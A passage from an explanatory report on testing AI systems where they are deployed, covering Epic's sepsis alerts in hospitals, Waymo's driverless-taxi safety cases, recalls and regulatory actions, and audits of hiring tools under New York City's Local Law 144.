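| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate, yet a larger share of its alerts were right than of Michigan's. The tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. With Michigan's false-positive rate, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. A lower sepsis rate does increase the share of alerts that are false, but the tool's accuracy also differed between sites, and here that difference outweighed the effect of MetroHealth's lower sepsis rate. A hospital therefore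 can't work out its false alerts by combining its own sepsis rate with a vendor's accuracy figures. It also can't copy another hospital's threshold, since a score of 14 caught as many cases at Michigan as a score of 37 did at Emory.

The second version did better than the first at every site, and it usually gave some warning before clinicians reacted. But staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers also had to leave out the 30% of sepsis cases that began within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the tool's scores are unreliable that early.

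Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have made the tool look more accurate than it is, because their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not test whether using the tool reduces deaths.

### How many hospitals test

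Michigan's medical school has researchers who want to publish studies like these. In a *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to find out what other hospitals do. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had checked them for accuracy using their own data and 44% for bias. Hospitals can check for bias by, for example, comparing the rate of false alarms among patients of different races.

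The figures rose the following year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same annual survey, found that 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, 57% had done so for bias, and 58% had evaluated or monitored most or all of them after launch. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three for most or all of them, while 33% did none.

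Hospitals that belong to a larger group are far more likely to test than independent ones:

| Checked most or all predictive models, 2024 | Part of a multi-hospital system | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 62% | 31% |
| After launch | 62% | 38% |

The gap in accuracy checks grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, because hospitals in larger groups improved while independent ones did not. Independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive AI, so fewer of their patients are exposed to untested tools than one might infer from the table.

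All of these figures are probably too high. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data, but not how they had done it. A hospital that repeated the mistakes described above by comparing whole-stay sepsis scores with billing codes could truthfully tick "all models".

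Money explains part of the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals with higher margins, and those that built their own tools, tested more often. Nong said in a news release, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*, that poorer hospitals buy products "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. So the hospitals with the most reason to test a tool on their own patients are the least likely to do it. Advisory Board (2025) summarises a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, in which large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their technology quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety in 2026, while small hospitals planned to spend 2.3% of presumably much smaller budgets.

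Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a tool's accuracy precisely, and more money doesn't solve this. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 20 of them develop sepsis. If the tool catches 12, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The hospital would need several years of data to narrow that range much, and by then the vendor may have changed the tool.

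### Rules, certificates and shared laboratories

A hospital that can't run its own test depends on what the vendor discloses. From January 2025, federal rules required vendors of certified record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists several of these facts, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. People in the field call this set of disclosures a model card.

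On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a deregulatory rule that eliminates the model cards, as reported by Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and ended up removing 14, but it still eliminated the model cards. At the proposal stage, according to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

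ONC had a point, because a model card can't replace a test. Epic had already given hospitals an accuracy figure for its first sepsis tool, and that figure was a poor guide to how the tool performed at Michigan. But a hospital that knew how the vendor had defined sepsis and which patients' data the tool was trained on could at least guess where it might fail. The requirement lasted less than two years, and the 2024 survey took place before it began, so the survey can't show whether model cards encouraged hospitals to test.

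Private bodies have moved in the other direction. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published joint guidance recommending that hospitals validate tools locally and monitor them (ASHE, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*). The Joint Commission added a certificate for responsible use of AI in June 2026. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first to earn one.

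The Joint Commission's AI certification covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it does not validate individual tools, so a certified hospital could still have a bad sepsis alert, though it should have a process for noticing the problem. The programme is voluntary, and the first hospitals to apply will probably be those that already test their tools. Local testing could spread to the others if the Joint Commission made it a condition of ordinary accreditation, which hospitals have much stronger reasons to want.

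CHAI also promoted assurance laboratories, which would test vendors' tools on records from many hospitals and share the results with buyers. This would help hospitals that have too few statisticians or cases. Critics objected that the large companies and hospitals behind such laboratories could end up judging their competitors' products. The sepsis studies suggest another objection, because pooled results from Michigan, Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth would have hidden the differences that each hospital needed to know about, including where to set its threshold. A laboratory could still screen out tools that do badly everywhere and give small hospitals a ready-made method for checking the rest.

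American hospitals still decide largely for themselves whether to test a tool like the Epic Sepsis Model. In September 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices after release, but the request does not require anyone to measure it. The European Union's AI Act puts some duties on deployers, and some insurers have begun to demand tests.

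### Note-writing assistants

Hospitals are also adopting ambient documentation tools, or AI scribes, which are harder to check than predictive tools. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of hospitals used an AI scribe in 2025, and 77% used generative AI of some kind. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into the patient record rose from about 32% to 61% in a year.

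A hospital can check a sepsis score against whether the patient developed sepsis, but a note drafted by an AI scribe has no single correct version. Counting errors isn't enough either, because a missing allergy, an invented symptom or a wrong dose can do more harm than a spelling mistake. To test a scribe, clinicians would have to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings, grade each error by the harm it could do, and check how many errors remained after the doctor had edited and signed the note. The last step matters because hospitals rely on doctors to catch mistakes, and a busy doctor may not read a fluent draft carefully. If the hospital deletes the recordings or the unedited drafts, nobody can do this comparison later.

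The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) now asks separately about local evaluation of generative tools. Its examples of accuracy are sensitivity and specificity for predictive models, but the much vaguer "usefulness of generated text" for generative ones. A doctor could find a draft useful even if it contained a dangerous error. Richwine and colleagues used this survey to study adoption and did not report the answers about evaluation, so it isn't yet clear how many hospitals test their AI scribes.

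Some evidence suggests that careful hospitals were slower to adopt generative AI. In the 2024 data, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with thorough local evaluation of predictive models were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it already. They may have been waiting for better ways to test it. Richwine and colleagues suggest that AI scribes spread quickly partly because hospitals see them as low-risk. Scribes also depend less on a hospital's own structured data, which makes them easier to install. Critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, lag behind in predictive AI, but they did not lag significantly in generative AI once the researchers accounted for other differences. If their capacity to test hasn't grown as well, more of them are now using tools they cannot check.

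### What a hospital needs

A hospital first needs a timestamped record of every score and a way to link each score to what happened to the patient. Michigan's 2024 study was comparatively easy because the tool had already scored every patient during normal care, so the researchers only had to extract the data. A hospital whose contract doesn't give it access to the stored scores would struggle to repeat the study.

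A hospital also needs a statistician and a clinician who will work on the question together. The sepsis tool's result moved from 87% to 53% because of choices about when sepsis begins and when a warning is too late to help, which are medical questions as much as statistical ones. Another choice is whether to count patients or individual scores. At Michigan, the second version had an AUROC of 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each stay once, but 0.75 when they tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours. The lower figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears. Michigan could draw on university researchers, and the 2024 study had money from Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation and a university programme. An ordinary hospital would have to pay for the work out of its operating budget.

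The best time to test a tool is before launch, while it runs silently and staff don't see its scores. Once staff rely on it, turning it off to measure it is risky. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

Somebody also has to act on the result. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one accountable group. Several groups may catch more problems, but each may also assume that another will make the decision. A committee is useful here only if it can change a threshold, restrict an alert to certain wards or switch the tool off, even if the department that bought it objects.

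Hospitals rarely seem to find that last step easy. Singh responded to his 2021 results by calling for tools that hospitals could easily test and could turn off if they weren't useful. Yet the first version kept triggering alerts at the University of Michigan until the second replaced it in November 2024, more than three years after those results. The hospital may have had good reasons, since a weak alert can be better than none and a replacement takes time to tune. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, which makes it awkward to have no warning system. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

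## Driverless taxis approved for particular places and conditions

A company needs permits from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in California, and the permits limit where and in what conditions the cars may drive. An American hospital, by contrast, can switch on a sepsis alert without asking a regulator. The best-known driverless taxi operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo is both developer and deployer, because it develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service.

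### Describing where a car may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. In June 2022, for example, California let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides on some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. Cars that drive only at night meet few schoolchildren or delivery vans, so their record is weak evidence of how safely they would drive on a weekday afternoon. A company that wants longer hours therefore needs new tests.

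Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving itself, but only within a restricted area or set of conditions, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody has to be ready to take over, so the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself when something goes wrong.

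### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company claims that its taxis will injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets of central Phoenix. It divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each: the cars avoid other road users, they recognise conditions outside their ODD, remote staff give them correct help, and engineers find faults quickly after a software update. A reviewer can challenge any part of the argument, for instance by asking whether the pedestrians in a simulation step off the kerb as unpredictably as real ones.

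The ODD determines what the evidence has to cover. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, pilots were not told, and fatal crashes followed. A safety case should reveal when evidence comes from a different context, but the company usually writes its own case and can leave out a hazard that nobody imagined. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that testing in general depends on anticipating the situations a system will meet.

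### How Waymo tests before and after launch

Waymo first tests new software in simulation. Engineers replay recorded drives and change details, such as the speed of a cyclist. They have also reconstructed real crashes. In a 2022 comparison, the simulated car avoided 75% of a set of collisions, while a model of a human driver who is always sober and attentive avoided 62.5%. Staff then stage difficult situations on a closed course, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked car, and check that the simulator predicted the car's response.

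Then the cars drive on public roads in each new city with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Once Waymo is satisfied with the results, it removes the specialist and starts carrying passengers, usually its own employees first and the public later. Waymo adds new areas and types of road in stages. It opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, years after it started on city streets.

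Testing will miss some faults, and releasing a service in stages limits the damage they do. A fault that occurs on average once in two million miles has about a 61% chance of never appearing in a million miles of supervised driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's driverless total as 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. The increase works out to more than three million miles a week, enough for the same fault to occur more than once a week.

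### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

The last step is to compare the cars' crash rate with that of people driving in the same places:

reduction = 1 − (driverless crashes per million miles ÷ human crashes per million miles)

The human crash rate is harder to estimate than the driverless one. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so comparing a company with the national average would make its cars look safer or more dangerous than they are, depending on where they drive. People also fail to report many minor crashes. Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo matched the human rates to the company's cities, road types and kind of vehicle. Their study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, serious injury or airbag deployment. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*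 (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims are a second measure. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which led to nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

| Outcome | Driverless miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
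|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 56.7 million | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 56.7 million | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Property-damage claims | 25.3 million | 88% | about 78% to 95% |
| Bodily-injury claims | 25.3 million | 92% | about 72% to 99% |

The two intervals for insurance claims are rough calculations from claim counts and treat the human-driver figures as exact. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

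Waymo employees wrote the crash study and co-wrote the insurance study, so neither is independent. But the crash study used crash data from federal reports that anyone can examine, and the insurer can lose money if it misjudges a risk. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage data from the companies because it compares the proportions of different crash types, not crash rates. It therefore can't show that driverless cars crash less often, though its results are consistent with Kusano's.

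Deaths are still too rare to show much about whether driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A good average can also hide a serious fault in one situation, especially if a software update introduces the fault after the study has ended.

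### Permits, crash reports and recalls

Federal law does not require a driverless taxi company to prove its software safe before launch, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts afterwards. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, well before some states began to require incident reports from AI developers. It can also investigate defects and press for a recall. For software, a recall often formally records a repair the company has already made. NHTSA (2025) lists a recall of 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software could make them hit chains and gates. Waymo finished the update in December 2024 and reported the defect in May 2025.

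Waymo can also be sued, and it has no separate driver or car owner to blame. But the state's power to suspend permits is the quickest of these pressures. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

That August, California let Cruise charge for rides at all hours across San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it would after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet.

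California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. It said the cars were an unreasonable risk and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars and paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

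Pulling out of traffic after a collision is usually sensible, so a test could easily have scored it as a success. Cruise's engineers needed to test what the car would do with a person underneath it. The company's managers also needed to tell the regulator plainly what had happened, because a permit system that relies on a company's own evidence cannot work if the regulator stops believing the company.

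### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are clear. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on.

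The feature had not caused this problem before the update. Kroll and colleagues warn that interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. Waymo's checks on the August release, whatever they included, did not catch the problem. The 56.7-million-mile crash study could not have caught it either, because the study ended seven months earlier. Even a newer crash study would have missed the fault, because it caused no collisions.

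Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles an hour and then passed a stopped school bus. Its engineers worked out the cause in October, after noticing that such events were becoming more frequent. By then a similar incident in Atlanta had reached the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. The federal reporting rule would not have alerted the agency, because the rule covers crashes and there had been none.

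Austin had unusually good evidence of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. The school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta instead depended on somebody happening to see the car. He suggests that other districts consider cameras before robotaxis arrive.

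Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It tested the new software and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district dated 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove on while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of these five violations may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but Waymo's assurance was at best premature.

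The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have temporarily removed school hours from the operational design domain (ODD), and Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of business a day, including both rush hours. Waymo refused. Koopman lists cheaper options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

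In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had materially improved. The exercise was a useful test of whether the cars recognise a bus, but a car park has no traffic behind the car and no children hurrying to catch the bus. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

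### What 2026 added

A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB report, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the software alone could have counted the car's behavior before that answer as a success. The remote staff are part of Waymo's deployed system, so testing in context has to include them, the picture they see, and the time they have to decide.

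Five human drivers passed the same bus. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before cameras were introduced. Waymo's cars made 24 from the start of the school year to mid-January. Waymo says that its cars do better than people around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that they may do ten times worse. To settle this, somebody would have to count how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, because violations per car or per mile don't account for that.

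The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since that month (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*), which may mean the later fixes worked. Even so, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November to find out whether the original recall had repaired the defect. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

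Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. It had issued a recall in 2026 after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Two days later the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

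As of late November, Waymo was staying off freeways while it worked on a permanent repair. The DMV could bar Waymo from one type of road and let the rest of the service continue, a much milder option than the one it used against Cruise. Texas did nothing comparable about the school buses. Koopman suggests a points system, like the one for human drivers' licences, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or to exclude the conditions it handles badly.

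Waymo will need a lot of evidence to return to freeways. After 11 incidents in 40 days, it would need about 109 days without an incident, at the same daily freeway mileage, to show with 95% confidence that it had cut the rate by 90%. A smaller fleet with safety drivers would need longer, so Waymo will probably rely heavily on simulations and staged lane closures, the kinds of tests that had not prevented the earlier incidents.

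### An operating domain for general AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes applying the ODD to AI systems in general. Instead of roads and weather, the description would cover the application, the people involved, the interfaces and data through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. Assessors would examine combinations of these to find hazards, then rank each hazard by probability times severity. For the refund chatbot, one combination might be a customer with poor English asking about a faulty product through a form that accepts only short messages.

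The obvious objection is that people use a general chatbot for almost anything, so no list of conditions could be complete. Khlaaf replies that aviation regulators do not certify "generic" aircraft but approve a particular design against particular requirements, and that AI assessors should likewise examine each intended use separately. This works well for a shop that knows what its chatbot is for, but much less well for a company that sells one assistant to hundreds of millions of people and earns money from uses it never planned.

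An operating domain also needs a boundary that the system can detect. A car can compare its position with a map and refuse to enter a freeway, but a chatbot has more difficulty noticing that a conversation about a late refund has become one about debt and despair. Cars have this problem too. Waymo's software could recognise a freeway but not always a closed lane on one, so the interim remedy excluded every freeway, including the great majority of stretches with no roadworks. AI companies could set similarly crude boundaries, based on the type of account or on what the system may do without approval, and accept losing some harmless uses.

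Measurement is another obstacle, and Khlaaf leaves estimating probabilities to future research. For driving, evaluators can count crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. A shop can do something similar for a refund chatbot by counting wrong answers per hundred questions and comparing the rate with its staff's. A general chatbot is harder to measure, because a million conversations about recipes reveal almost nothing about the few in which a user is in danger, and people disagree about whether to compare it with a friend, a doctor or nobody at all.

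Ownership makes repairs easier too. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days because it owned them all, whereas many hospitals were slow to replace Epic's first sepsis model. A vendor that hosts its chatbot could update it as fast as Waymo updated its cars, but each shop would still have to retest the chatbot.

The shop could copy the staged release more easily than the crash statistics. At first, the chatbot could answer only questions about order status and pass everything else to staff, then start handling refunds once test results were good enough. The shop would also need to decide beforehand which results would make it return refunds to staff, because by then customers would be used to the chatbot handling them and the shop might have fewer staff to answer questions.

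## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

An employer in New York City that uses software to screen job applicants may have to hire an outside auditor every year to check the software for bias, and then publish the results. The City Council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law was the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems. Auditors are supposed to use records of real applicants, so the law could have made context-specific evaluation an annual routine for every employer that relies on such software.

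### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to automated employment decision tools. These use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. A program that ranks CVs or an online game that rates applicants' willingness to take risks could qualify.

Whether a hiring tool needs an audit depends largely on the word "substantially". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits it to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two shops buy the same CV-ranking program to help choose whom to interview. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight, and experience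 and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. The final rules did define machine learning more broadly than the December 2022 draft, but the test of how much weight a tool carries in a decision probably matters more, because it depends on how an employer describes its own decisions, which outsiders can't observe.

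A covered employer may use a tool only if an auditor with no stake in the tool or the employer has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

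These duties fall on the employer, even if a vendor built the tool and holds most of the data. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not require the employer to change the tool or stop using it, however bad the audit result.

### The impact ratio

The required audit is mostly one calculation, which the auditor repeats for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

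If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Auditors in New York calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require them to check for bias by age or disability.

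Some tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, however, and the cut-off can change the result. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. At the median, the lower-scoring group has an impact ratio of about 0.85, which looks acceptable. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio is about 0.66.

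When a group is small, selecting one more person can change its ratio substantially. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that the audits often contain no ratios for Indigenous applicants.

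An impact ratio also can't show whether a tool chooses staff well. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. An employer that cited such a result as proof that a tool is safe or works well would be misjudging its construct validity, because the ratio measures only one kind of fairness.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

The rules let auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool. The combined figures can look fine when none of the employers' own figures do:

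| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.33 (men) |
| A and B pooled | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is of little use to a woman applying to employer A, because the disparity against men at employer B doesn't help her.

An employer may rely on an audit that includes other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor the records from its own use. The rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the data and don't require a separate result for each employer. Employer A could therefore hand over its 200 records, publish the ratio of 1.00 and comply. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the summary must explain how the test data was produced.

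This problem appears in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, before the city began enforcing its law. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

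Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each of its models, so employers can't assume that a careful vendor has already fixed the problem. The problem may be larger than measured, since roughly 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and his colleagues recommend measuring each position separately and note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference.

Pooling has a good justification. Suppose a small employer uses a perfectly fair tool that selects half of all applicants, and 40 men and 40 women apply. The impact ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance roughly three times in ten. Pooled records give a steadier figure, and an employer that has never used a tool has no records of its own. But an average across many employers doesn't show how the tool performs at any one of them, much as pooled results from four health systems would have hidden how differently Epic's sepsis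 tool performed at each. The city could have required employers to publish both the pooled ratio and their own ratio, with a margin of error for the latter.

Pooled records can also show whether the same people are being rejected by many employers, which no employer could see in its own data. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to look for this pattern.

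### What employers have published

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for the required audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of them chosen because they had hired Cornell graduates. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

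These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report where the students didn't find it, or sent notices by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

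Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits of tools from 22 vendors. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 25 reports from 2023, they found 2024 successors for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool.

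Wright and his colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and her colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The studies used different samples, and the 53% is a share of audits, not of individual ratios. An audit covers many groups, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it.

Neither figure is very reliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45 of the 100 women whose sex is on record, for a ratio of 0.90. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues made a similar, deliberately extreme assumption for the audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of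 the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Sixteen percent of the reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results had nothing to do with the tool. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses, which pooling would allow. In 62% of audits, the researchers couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

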